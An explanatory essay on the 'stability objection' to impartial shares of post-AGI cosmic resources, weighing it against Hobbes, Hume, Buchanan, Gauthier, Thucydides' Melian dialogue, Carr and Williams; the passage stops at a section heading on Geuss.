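# Stability and enforceability as objections to impartial shares of the long-term future

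## What does the stability objection say?

The stability objection is an argument against dividing the resources of the long-term future impartially. An impartial share is one that can be justified without counting what its holder could take or defend by force. Proponents of the objection argue that parties strong enough to take more will do so, and conclude that an impartial division is either pointless to set up or not required by justice. Versions of the argument go back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote about sovereigns and subjects, and recent writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to stars and galaxies.

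### Why people discuss the division now

The newer debate starts from expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. If AGI sped up research and industry enough, energy and matter beyond Earth could become usable, and somebody would have to decide who gets them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* in 2026. The essay mentions permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's energy and fractional titles to stars as possible forms of property. One of its imagined wagers is about whether anyone distributes space resources for private ownership by 2060. Such resources could be worth far more than everything people own today. If so, the rule for allocating the first claims would largely decide who is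 rich.

Early allocations might also last. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the long-term future is largely settled. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an early lock-in could keep later generations from a very good future even if most of them wanted one. The essay also explains why groups might divide the cosmos instead of fighting over a single plan for it. In its example, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group would then get a future close to the best it could hope for.

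The technology needed to dominate space does not exist yet. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* compared the gap between today's space engineering and a self-replicating factory that could dominate the asteroid belt to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. The commenter also doubted that conditions in space, such as radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets, favour permanent dominance by one actor. The stability objection is weaker if nobody dominates, because it depends on some actor being strong enough to overturn the division.

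### An equal division and a division by power

Forethought's essay on early agreements gives a simple example of an impartial division. Suppose the United States credibly commits to defending and administering some number of stars as the property of its citizens. It then gives every citizen a "star credit", an equal fractional claim to those stars that the holder may freely sell or trade. The size of the claim does not depend on a citizen's wealth or on what they could have taken without the scheme. Forethought uses the example to ask whether people could sign contracts over such windfalls in advance, and does not recommend it as policy.

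*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing how forecasters at the AI Futures Project would like the arrival of advanced AI to go, includes a similar scheme. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved its account of who gets how many galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because it feared policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. Denkenberger, commenting on Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026), summed up the idea as an equal, saleable share for every person. Very roughly, each share would include an Earth-sized piece of a Dyson swarm (a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun), one star in the Milky Way and one galaxy.

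Equal claims may not stay equal if people can sell them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. As Forethought recounts, most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with the assets. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique of the Plan A scheme, predicts the same outcome for tradable galaxies and proposes banning their sale. This is a serious worry, but it differs from the stability objection, which is about people taking what others hold without buying it.

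The star-credit example also includes an enforcer. The credits have value because the United States defends the stars against outsiders and keeps the register at home. They are impartial only among Americans, and everyone else gets nothing. Without an enforcer, the division may look very different, as another of Forethought's examples shows. In it, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. If they reach no agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others if it chooses. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1.

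Each party's disagreement point is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. Here the disagreement point is a gamble. If one power has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would get about 9,000 units on average without a deal, and its rival would get about 1,000. A power-tracking share is proportional to what its holder could secure without an agreement, so by this measure the two shares would be in a ratio of about nine to one. An impartial division would ignore those odds. It might split the resources equally between the two states, or it might divide them by population, which would give China about four times the American share. Either rule is compatible with impartiality, but dividing the resources according to missiles or computing power is not.

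### Two conceptions of justice

Someone might accept that the strong will insist on shares that track power and still deny that such shares are just. Whether that position makes sense depends on what justice is. The standard account of the disagreement over that question comes from the political philosopher Brian Barry, whose *Theories of Justice* (1989) separates two answers that he thought other writers had mixed together.

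Justice as mutual advantage is the view that just terms are those that self-interested parties would each gain by keeping, given their actual power. People accept limits on their actions because they expect to do better under those limits than in open conflict. So nobody has a reason to accept less than they could get without an agreement (the disagreement point), and a party with a strong fallback can hold out for more.

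Justice as impartiality, as Barry defined it, holds that just terms are those rational people would agree on if nobody could turn bargaining power into advantage. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, describes the motive for acting justly on this view as the belief that what happens to other people matters in itself, so a person can have good reason to act justly even if they never benefit from it.

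The two conceptions also differ on who has a claim. Nielsen points out that people who cannot retaliate, such as young children, the severely disabled and future generations, have no bargaining power, and so fall outside justice altogether on the mutual advantage view. Most of the people who would live with a division of the long-term future do not exist yet. Under justice as mutual advantage they get whatever present parties choose to leave them, while justice as impartiality counts their interests from the start.

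Barry favoured impartiality, and he, Will Kymlicka and Allen Buchanan denied that mutual advantage is a theory of justice at all. Barry's later book, *Justice as Impartiality*, added a third theory, justice as reciprocity. Wolff (1996) questioned whether we must choose one of the three and argued for keeping all three. The stability objection draws mostly on mutual advantage and impartiality. Barry came close to stating it when he observed, in describing the mutual advantage view, that if terms failed to reflect differences in bargaining power, parties whose power exceeded their share would have an incentive to upset them.

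### The argument in steps

Applied to the long-term future, the objection runs as follows.

1. Impartial shares differ from the shares that the parties' power would secure.
2. Parties whose power would secure them more than an impartial share will take more.
3. If stronger parties will overturn an allocation, then justice does not require it, or it is not worth adopting.

So justice does not require impartial shares of the long-term future, or they are not worth adopting.

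Premise (1) depends on how power is distributed. If every party were equally strong, an equal division would also match the distribution of power, and the objection would not apply. Several writers expect power to be unequal. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, tends to concentrate power because human labour soon loses its value and those who can pay for the most computation get the most thinking done. People who now have leverage because others need their work would lose it, but their impartial shares would stay the same size.

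Premise (2) is a strong prediction. Much of the case for it comes from Forethought's essay, which argues that once a party to a resource-sharing deal becomes confident that it could take most of the resources by defecting, it has a strong self-interested reason to defect. States usually keep treaties partly because breaking them damages their reputation and invites sanctions, but these threats would do little to deter a party that would end up able to dominate everyone who might punish it. One such party is enough to end an equal division, even if all the others keep to it. However, a party with a self-interested reason to defect may still not do so, and premise (2) requires both the reason and the defection.

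Premise (3) contains two claims joined by "or", one about what is just and one about what is worth adopting. The claim about justice follows easily for anyone who holds that just terms are those each party gains by keeping, given its actual power. On that view, an equal division is not just if a strong party would gain by breaking it. Anyone who accepts justice as impartiality needs a separate argument for the claim. The claim about what is worth adopting does not depend on either conception of justice. Someone could believe that every human being is owed an equal share of the stars and still advise a government against announcing one because they expect the announcement to achieve nothing.

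### Unstable, unenforceable or harmful

People who raise the stability objection may mean that an impartial allocation would not last, that nobody could enforce it, or that trying it would do damage. They often conflate these claims, but each requires different evidence and can be true when the others are false.

An allocation is stable if it tends to persist because no party able to change it has sufficient reason to do so. It is enforceable if some agent or mechanism can make violations fail or leave the violator no better off. An allocation can be stable without an outside enforcer. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a universe in which defence is much easier than attack, so each star system could govern itself without much fear of conquest even if no police force patrolled between them. Such terms are self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps them because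 doing so is its best choice if the others do the same.

A division can also be enforceable but unstable. The American government could stop citizens from seizing each other's star credits, so the division would be enforceable among them. It might still be unstable, because the government could cancel the credits.

Distance makes enforcement harder in space than on Earth. Forethought notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each would prefer to leave the response to the others. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the assumption that property rights would survive the arrival of superhuman AI, and attributes that assumption to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". If that is right, a galaxy bought with stock in an AI company would be no safer than one given out as a birthright, so the problem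 is not limited to equal shares.

Impartial shares could do harm even if the allocation succeeds, because an enforcer strong enough to protect them might itself be dangerous. Forethought proposes sending an AI guard with every colonising probe, but warns that the guards could lock in bad rules and that a bug common to all of them would be a single point of failure across every settled star system. An agreement can also fail without doing much harm. Forethought observes elsewhere that parties may reasonably accept some chance that a deal falls apart, especially if they can recover what they staked. Someone who opposes an impartial division as too dangerous to try therefore has to say what the damage would be and who would suffer it.

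In the numbered argument, premises (1) and (2) together predict instability. The lack of an enforcer is one reason to believe premise (2). Harm is a reason to believe the part of premise (3) about what is worth adopting.

### Which premise each reply denies

One reply, about "ought" and "can", denies premise (3), in particular the claim that justice does not require what the strong will overturn. Its defenders hold that a prediction about what powerful parties will do does not settle what they ought to do. Nielsen, for example, grants that the powerful have an incentive to upset terms that ignore their power, but calls that incentive morally irrelevant to whether they should keep the terms.

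One can deny premise (2) by appealing to norms. A party that could take more may choose not to, because it regards the existing shares as legitimate or because the soldiers, officials and allies it relies on do. Others deny premise (2) because they expect that parties could build AI systems to enforce the terms they agree to. A party whose power would once have secured it a larger share would then fail if it tried to take more, or would not benefit from doing so.

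One can also grant premise (2) and argue that power-tracking shares are no more stable. Shares that match today's balance of power stop matching it when the balance moves, and the party that has gained strength then has the same reason to demand more. This reply bears on which allocation is worth adopting, since an allocation's fragility is a reason to reject it only if some alternative is less fragile. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* reports that the *AI 2040* team raise a related harm, which is that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets the future, they will spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

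## Why did Hobbes and later contract theorists tie terms to power?

Social contract theorists explain political rules as terms people would agree to to escape conflict. Several of them held that these terms must reflect what each party could do if the agreement collapsed. Their work offers support for premises (2) and (3) of the stability objection, but also some of the best reasons to doubt both. Thomas Hobbes, who wrote during the English civil wars, is the main example, because he began from the power of individuals and ended by recommending equal terms.

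### Equality and war in Hobbes

Hobbes starts chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by claiming that nature made people nearly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest person can still kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. So people are nearly equal in how vulnerable they are, and nobody is strong enough to safely ignore everyone else.

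Hobbes thinks this equality leads to war. People with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to come in a group and take it, and the new owners are then in the same danger. Hobbes calls the most reasonable defence "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as possible until nobody left is a threat. Even people who would be content with modest holdings have to do this, because some neighbours enjoy conquest and would otherwise become too strong to resist.

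This is close to premise (2), the claim that parties able to secure more than an impartial share will take more. But Hobbes gives three motives for taking more: gain, safety and reputation. A party might overturn a division it was happy with because it feared what others would do with their shares. Hobbes doubted that individuals had ever lived in this condition all over the world at once, but he thought sovereigns always had, facing each other like gladiators with forts, guns and spies on their frontiers.

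### Promises without an enforcer

In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14, Hobbes defines laws of nature as rules that reason discovers for staying alive. The second law requires each person to give up their right to everything, provided that others do the same, and to accept only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves.

One party to an agreement usually has to act first. Hobbes calls a contract a covenant when at least one party promises to do its part later. If neither party has yet performed and no common power can compel them to, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void, because whoever performs first is at the other's mercy. Political scientists now call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep terms that it will later be able and inclined to break. Hobbes saw only two things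 that could strengthen a promise, fear of the consequences of breaking it and pride in not needing to break it. He thought such pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or command.

Hobbes then makes enforcement part of the definition of justice. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15, he defines injustice as failing to perform a covenant. Because fear of non-performance makes covenants invalid, he concludes that nothing is just or unjust until some power can make people lose more than they gain by breaking them. On this definition, a party that overturns an unenforced division does no injustice. If the definition is right, premise (3) needs almost no further argument.

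### The reply to the Foole

Hobbes next takes up an objection from someone he calls the Foole. The Foole agrees that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust, but he asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable when the breaker would benefit, particularly if the gain would put the breaker beyond other people's power. One of his examples is seizing a kingdom. A party that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking a resource-sharing deal is in much the same position.

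Hobbes limits his reply to cases in which the other side has already performed or some power can compel performance. He says that we should judge an action by what a person could foresee, so a gamble that happens to succeed was still unreasonable. He also argues that nobody can survive a state of war without confederates. People who announce that they think it reasonable to deceive those who help them can enter or stay in an alliance only if its members make a mistake, and nobody can plan on such mistakes. Hobbes adds that an attempt to seize a throne is unlikely to succeed, and that a usurper who does succeed teaches others to try the same.

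This is a good reply to anyone who needs allies and cannot be sure of winning. It is weaker against someone who breaks covenants secretly, since that person announces nothing. It also fails against a party that can confidently predict victory and will need no allies afterwards. Hobbes assumed that such confidence was rare. He remarks in chapter 14 that people in the state of nature discover who is stronger only by fighting.

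### Equal terms for people who think themselves equal

Hobbes argues that even the strong should accept equal terms. His ninth law of nature requires everyone to acknowledge others as their natural equals. If people are naturally equal, they should admit it. If they are not, those who think themselves equal will still refuse to make peace except on equal terms, so the others have to grant them equality anyway. This second reason holds even if the weaker side overestimates its strength, as long as its refusal to make peace would harm the stronger side.

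Hobbes's tenth law of nature forbids anyone making peace from keeping a right that they would not be content to let everyone else keep. He calls people who break this law arrogant, and notes that the Greeks called the desire for more than one's share *pleonexia*. He also requires arbitrators to distribute equally. People should use in common whatever they cannot divide, and draw lots for anything they can neither divide nor share. He counts first seizure as a kind of lot, so the first possessor may keep an indivisible thing. This rule hardly helps someone racing to claim every galaxy, because people could divide the galaxies among many owners.

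Hobbes's shares are equal but not impartial, because his case for equality depends on people who get less being able to fight. If they could not fight, his argument would provide no reason to give them anything.

Hobbes also says that these laws always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so a person must want them to take effect and sincerely try to bring that about. But he thinks they require action only when others can be expected to act likewise, since someone who keeps modest terms among people who do not will become their prey. This partly supports premise (3), because nobody has to honour an equal division alone. But Hobbes says that a party that has good security that others will comply, and still refuses to comply itself, "seeketh not peace, but war".

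### A party that nobody can hurt

Hobbes considered the case of an invulnerable person. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he argues that God's right to rule comes from his irresistible power. On his account, everyone originally had a right to rule over everyone else, and people gave it up only because none of them could enforce it. If one man had possessed irresistible power, Hobbes says, he would have had no reason not to rule the rest at his own discretion, so the arguments for equal terms would not apply to him.

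In "Of Justice", section 3 of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume reached a similar conclusion without mentioning God. He imagined a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel the effects of its resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us. They would have no property, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". As *Hume on Resentment* points out, they could obey orders, hand over what they had and resent their inferior status, but they would have no part in the conventions that create rights and no benefit from them.

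Hume's reason is that justice exists only because it is useful. If nature supplied everyone with more than they could want, he says, nobody would bother with property, and in a famine or a shipwreck people would rightly ignore it. He thinks rules of justice would also be useless between humans and the weak creatures, because humans' power over them is so secure that using it never causes any inconvenience. But he counts only inconvenience to the powerful. The creatures would gain a great deal from a rule that protected their possessions. Since Hume says that justice comes from public utility, his conclusion follows only if the creatures are not part of the public.

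Hume's examples also suggest that powerful people overestimate their position. He thought that animals really are helpless against humans. But he says that European colonists' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted them to *imagine* the same of the people they colonized, and that they then abandoned even humanity. He adds that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, yet women commonly manage to break up the male alliance and share in the rights of society. Total helplessness seems to be rare among humans, but a party with a real decisive strategic advantage would be right to think others were helpless against it.

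Later in the same section, Hume argues separately against equal possessions. He grants that whenever we depart from equality, we take more satisfaction from the poor than we add to the rich. But he thinks differences in people's skill, care and industry would soon undo any equal division. To prevent this, officials would have to watch for and punish every new inequality, and an authority with that much power would soon become tyrannical. This argument supports the part of premise (3) about what is worth adopting, though it applies mainly to schemes that keep holdings equal forever. A one-off grant of equal star credits would allow inequality to develop afterwards.

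### Buchanan's natural distribution

Hobbes and Hume both connected justice to some degree of equality. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan asked instead whether law and property could emerge among self-interested people who might start out very unequal.

In *Constitutional Contract*, the book's fourth chapter, two people share an island, and at first each lives off their own work. A spends six units of effort to get ten units of bananas, and B spends five to get twelve. This cannot last, because each could do better by stealing from the other. Both put effort into raiding and guarding until neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Buchanan, following his colleague Winston Bush, calls the holdings at that point the natural distribution, which serves as the disagreement point for any later bargain.

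Raiding and guarding use up effort that could have produced food, so both people can gain from a disarmament contract in which each agrees to raid and guard less. Neither has to accept the other's holdings as legitimate. But if one of them is much stronger, Buchanan says, the strong might kill the weak, or might prefer to let them work and seize almost everything they produce. The weak could then agree to produce for the strong in exchange for keeping something above bare subsistence. He calls this a slave contract and treats it as a contract like any other, because both sides do better than they would without it.

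People may be unable to agree even on the rule that they keep what they produce, since a successful raider can be better off in anarchy than living on their own work. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory*, quotes Buchanan as saying that some people may have to make unilateral transfers before anyone can establish claims to goods. The weaker party might have to give goods to the stronger one before the stronger one would recognise property at all.

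### Renegotiation when power shifts

Buchanan contributes most directly to the stability objection in the fifth chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. He argues that the natural distribution still matters after people have made a contract, because they compare their rights with what they could expect from a fresh negotiation. He illustrates this with new figures for A and B.

| | A's units | B's units |
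|---|---|---|
| Anarchy at the start | 10 | 2 |
| First contract | 15 | 7 |
| Anarchy after B grows stronger | 6 | 6 |
| Possible new contract | 13 | 9 |

Under the first contract, each person gets five units more than in anarchy. Once B has grown stronger, B gains only one unit from the contract while A gains nine. A can see that B has little to lose by breaking it, so A may willingly give up two units for greater security and still do well. If they applied the original rule of five extra units each, they would both end up with 11 units.

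In the same example, a party can have the power to bargain for more without having a reason to overturn an equal division. At the start, a division of the 22 units that tracks power would give A about 18 and B about 4. An equal division would give A 11, which is more than the 10 A could get in anarchy. A might refuse to sign an equal contract in the hope of a better one, but A would lose by going back to conflict, though this depends on how much the conflict wastes.

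In a larger population, people rely on a state to enforce the contract. Buchanan expects somebody in A's position to concede nothing as long as they trust the state to protect their rights. But the state may become less willing to do so as those rights move further from the natural distribution. Children inherit terms they never agreed to and feel less bound by them. In his illustration, with enforcement unchanged, violations rise from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of all behaviour. The community then has to spend more on enforcement or renegotiate.

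He also expects people who hold non-human resources, such as land, to be more exposed to theft than people who live by their own skills. This is because a thief can use stolen land without its owner's help but usually can't benefit from a skill without the person who has it. By that reasoning, a title to a distant galaxy would be highly exposed to theft.

Buchanan makes two concessions that weaken the objection. First, he says that on strictly economic grounds, people who can escape punishment have as much reason to break rules that favour them as rules that do not. A mismatch between rights and power therefore matters because it weakens people's loyalty to the rules and raises the cost of enforcement, not because it creates the temptation to defect. Second, he accepts that a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights, although he thinks this would become increasingly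 hard for a democratic one.

Buchanan also doesn't think that strength entitles anyone to change the terms alone. In his view, people may revise basic rights only by agreement, and a government that imposes a change without it violates the contract. This is hard to reconcile with his slave contract, which the weak accept under threat. In *Exchanges with and without the sword*, Meadowcroft (2023) notes that Buchanan's ideal was a society in which no person exerts power over another, and argues that Buchanan could have added a right of exit to distinguish free exchanges from those made under threat.

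### Gauthier on coerced terms

A similar distinction is central to the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier accepted that justice is a matter of mutual advantage, but denied that what a party had gained by coercion should count in its favour in the bargain.

He first needed a better answer to the Foole. A straightforward maximiser, in his terms, always does whatever serves it best given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, provided that the joint arrangement benefits it and comes close to being fair. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays 2/3, mutual non-cooperation pays 1/3 and being exploited pays 0. Let *r* be the fraction of constrained maximisers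 in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit one of them. Their expected payoffs are:

- constrained maximiser: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- straightforward maximiser: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*, where *p* is the chance of successful recognition, *q* is the chance of exploitation, and *r* is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, successful recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If nearly everyone is, it has to be about twice as likely. Gauthier's answer improves on Hobbes's because the Foole can lose out without announcing his views. But it depends on modest stakes. If the payoff from exploiting someone were 100 instead of 1, the ratio would have to be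 about 300 even if nearly everyone were constrained.

Gauthier's second step changed the starting point of the bargain. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. You have worsened my position if I would have fared better in your absence. On Buchanan's island, the proviso would cancel the gains from raiding, so negotiations would begin near the point where each person keeps what they produce. The parties would then share the gains from cooperation so that the largest proportional concession anyone makes is as small as possible.

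Gauthier does not let parties gain a bargaining advantage from the power to seize things from others, but the shares could still be very unequal, because people who produce more on their own start with more. A party that could settle distant stars alone without making anyone worse off would enter the negotiations already owning them.

Gauthier illustrated the need for the proviso with a parable. A society of masters keeps slaves by force, which is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. Both groups could gain if the slaves served voluntarily and the masters gave up their whips and guards, so they agree to do this. But once the masters have dismantled their means of coercion, the former slaves no longer have any reason to serve, and the bargain collapses. Gauthier concluded that rational people will not willingly keep terms that only make sense as a way of avoiding coercion,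 though Barry disputed this claim about compliance. Gauthier added that people who did keep such terms would be rewarding others for using force.

Hobbes, by contrast, thought coerced promises were binding. In chapter 14 he says that a prisoner of war whose captors trust him to pay his ransom must pay it, and that a weaker prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Gauthier's view is more plausible where the stronger party disarms. But masters who could easily rebuild their forces might go on getting obedience through the threat alone, as A and B do in Buchanan's two-person model. Gauthier could reply that this is just slavery that takes less effort to maintain. That is true, but it might last a long time if the effort is small enough.

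### Which premises these authors support

Buchanan gives the most support to premise (2), since he describes how a change in relative power puts pressure on existing rights. But he predicts pressure to renegotiate, which may or may not end in a seizure. Hobbes supports the premise for parties with no common power over them, though he argues in his reply to the Foole that vulnerable parties would be unwise to act as the premise describes. Gauthier gives reasons to doubt the premise wherever parties can read each other's intentions fairly well and need each other's cooperation.

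Hobbes and Hume support the part of premise (3) about justice. Hobbes holds that there is no injustice without an enforcer, and Hume that there is none without a victim who can make resentment felt. Buchanan tries not to rely on any idea of justice, so he can only support the claim that an unstable division is not worth adopting. Gauthier agrees that just terms must benefit everyone who keeps them. But he measures the benefit from a starting point without coercion, so a strong party's ability to overturn a division by force does not show that it may justly do so.

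Hobbes comes closest to saying that the strong may take everything, but he says it only of irresistible power, which he attributes to God. In his view, anyone else who demands more than an equal share breaks a law of nature. Buchanan's strong party leaves the weak a little because it would lose more by fighting them. Gauthier's proviso protects the weak much better, but he justified it by the prospect of cooperation, and he accepted that a morality of mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to offer. Only Hume's duty of humanity would still cover people who could neither resist nor be useful, and they would have no right to anything they received under it.

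## What do political realists add?

Someone who calls an impartial division of the long-term future unrealistic could be drawing on either of two schools of thought. Realists in international relations (IR) claim that states with no common authority above them keep agreements only while it suits them. Realist political philosophers object to treating politics as applied ethics. Both schools count Thucydides and Hobbes as ancestors, but Rossi and Sleat (2014) observe in their survey *Realism in Normative Political Theory* that the philosophers revived realism with barely any acknowledgement of the IR tradition. IR realists mostly try to predict what powerful parties will do, whereas the philosophers ask what could make anyone's power legitimate.

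### The Melian dialogue

The classic statement of IR realism is the *Melian Dialogue*, from the Athenian historian Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, an island that Spartans had colonised. The Melians had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys, who offered to let the Melians keep their country if they became tribute-paying allies.

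The envoys refuse to discuss whether this is fair. In Rex Warner's translation, they tell the Melians that "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel". They later say that gods and men rule wherever they can, by a necessary law of their nature, and that the Melians would do the same if they were as strong. The remark about justice resembles Hume's view that people owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them. The supposed law of nature is a prediction, and a stronger version of premise (2), that parties able to take more will do so.

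Since the envoys will talk only about interests, the Melians try to show that restraint would benefit Athens. In Richard Crawley's translation, hosted online by Fordham University, they argue that letting people in danger appeal to fairness benefits everyone, including Athens, which might fall one day and need it. The envoys say they will take that risk. The Melians then warn that an attack on them will turn every other neutral state into an enemy. The envoys are more worried about their own subjects, who would take Melian independence as a sign that Athens was afraid. The Melians also hope for help from Sparta, but the envoys reply that the Spartans consider what is expedient to be just and will not cross a sea that Athens controls.

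The Melians refused the offer, and the Athenians besieged them. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, but they surrendered the following winter after some of their own people betrayed them. The Athenians killed all the grown men they took, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 colonists to the island.

Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet and could no longer import food by sea. Xenophon reports in *Hellenica* that nobody in the city slept the night the news came, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Almost all their remaining allies deserted them. The Spartan admiral Lysander gathered the surviving Melians and gave them back their island. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but the Spartans said they would not enslave a city that had served Greece so well against the Persians. They made the Athenians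 pull down their walls, surrender all but twelve ships and follow Sparta in war.

So the Melians were wrong about Spartan help but right that Athens might need to appeal to fairness. At Melos, the Athenian envoys had dismissed their city's record against Persia as a pretence nobody would believe, yet the Spartans gave that record as their reason for sparing Athens. The Spartans may have had other reasons, since they gained a disarmed ally. Still, they took less than they could have, which is hard to reconcile with a law of nature without exceptions.

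The comparison with the long-term future is imperfect. Athens attacked Melos partly because its hold on its own subjects was insecure. A party with a decisive strategic advantage would lack that motive, because it would have no restless subjects to impress. But it would also have no reason to listen to the Melians' best argument, because it would not expect to need mercy later.

### Carr on the limits of realism

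The British historian E. H. Carr brought this way of thinking into the modern study of international politics with *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), in which he attacked the hopes for world order that followed the First World War. Schwarz (2015), in *E.H. Carr and the Realities of World Politics*, quotes Carr describing realism as the belief that wisdom lies in accepting existing forces and tendencies and adapting to them. A government that applied this advice to space would work out who was likely to become able to seize the galaxies, then make the best deal it could with them.

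Carr thought realists did a necessary job when they exposed high-minded schemes that served the privileged. But in *The Limitations of Realism*, a chapter from a modern reissue of the book, Carr (2016) argued that nobody can be a consistent realist, because such a person would have no finite goal, no emotional appeal, no right to make moral judgements and no ground for action. He also applied the realists' method to their own beliefs, arguing that people who call a political trend irresistible commonly lack the desire or the interest to resist it. Rood (2025) traces Carr's contrast between utopians and realists to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who argued that people's ideas depend on their social position. If the head of a rocket company says that a scramble for the stars is inevitable, Carr's readers should ask what the company would gain from one, though the prediction could still be true.

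Carr concluded that political thought needs both utopia and reality. In a passage reprinted in The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, he writes that pure realism offers only "a naked struggle for power", which makes any international society impossible. After demolishing one utopia, people have to build another, which critics will eventually demolish too. Many readers have missed this half of his argument. According to *EH Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, a study of the reception of Carr's book, one of the most widely cited articles on Carr largely sidelines his utopianism and radicalism.

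IR realism therefore offers some support for premise (2), though how much depends on what "while it suits them" means. If a treaty suits a state whenever the state wants to keep its word, then every kept treaty fits the theory and the theory predicts nothing. If only wealth and security count, the history of treaties could refute the claim. Neither reading supports premise (3), which is about what is just or worth adopting. The Athenian envoys made a separate claim about justice but gave no argument for it.

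### Williams on the justification of power

In his posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the philosopher Bernard Williams criticised what he called political moralism, the view that morality comes before politics. Utilitarians hold this view when they treat politics as a tool for achieving whatever their theory recommends. John Rawls held it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when he used moral principles to limit how anyone may exercise power. A philosopher who works out impartial shares of the universe and hands them to governments to carry out would also be a political moralist.

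Williams started from what he called the first political question, which is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because people cannot settle any other political question until they answer it. He took the question from Hobbes but added that no answer is permanent, because circumstances change and people need a solution all the time. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to divide ownership of the galaxies permanently, whether equally or according to strength.

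Williams held that a legitimate state must offer a justification of its power to each person it rules, because a state that keeps order by terrorising people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. He called this requirement the basic legitimation demand. One of his examples is the Helots, whom the Spartans held in slavery and openly regarded as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials taking office renewed a declaration of war on them. Williams says that when the Helots "revolted", they were simply fighting back.

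Williams tried to derive the demand from the nature of politics instead of from a moral theory. Suppose A coerces B. If A claims nothing further, the two are in effect at war. But if A also says that B would be wrong to fight back, A is claiming that their relationship differs from war, and owes B an explanation of the difference. A's superior strength cannot be that explanation, because A could have had the same strength in a war. Williams treated it as an axiom that power does not justify itself.

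The envoys at Melos claimed no right to the island, so they were openly making war. Williams did not excuse such conduct, and he thought slavery like the Helots' surely violates rights. But his argument applies most directly to conquerors who want their victims to accept the result. If a company seized most of the reachable galaxies and called anyone who tried to take one back a thief, it would seem to be in the same position as A, although Williams was writing about states and their subjects. The company would be using force against people while telling them they would be wrong to resist, so it would have to give them a reason other than its ability to win.

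The company would have to do more than get people to agree. Under what Williams called the critical theory principle, someone's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. If the company also ran the schools and the news, and everyone a generation later thought its holdings were fair, their opinion would be poor evidence that the holdings were legitimate. Williams explicitly included children growing up under a system among the people who need an explanation of it, whereas justice as mutual advantage leaves children out.

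Williams admitted that it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief. Every government influences what its citizens think to some extent. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is in tension with Williams's aim of drawing political norms from political life itself. Other critics suspect that the basic legitimation demand is really a moral principle, a charge that Hall (2015) rejects in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*. Sleat thinks realists need not win this argument, because their position does not depend on political norms being non-moral. The stability objection does not depend on it either. If the demand is moral, it is one more moral reason not to let strength decide people's shares, and if it is not, even people who want to keep moral philosophy out of politics have a reason not to.

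Williams asked for terms that are acceptable to each subject, which does not entitle anyone to an equal share. People might accept less than others for a good reason, such as the others having done the work of settling a star system. So a share that tracks power might be legitimate, but only if someone can justify it on grounds other than power.

Williams also did not insist that a settlement be permanent. Rawls used the term modus vivendi for a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, and he wanted citizens to have more than a "mere" modus vivendi. Williams remarked that people who have one are already lucky. A realist who agreed with Williams could support a division of space that might eventually break down, provided it kept the peace until then.

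### Geuss and the question of who benefits

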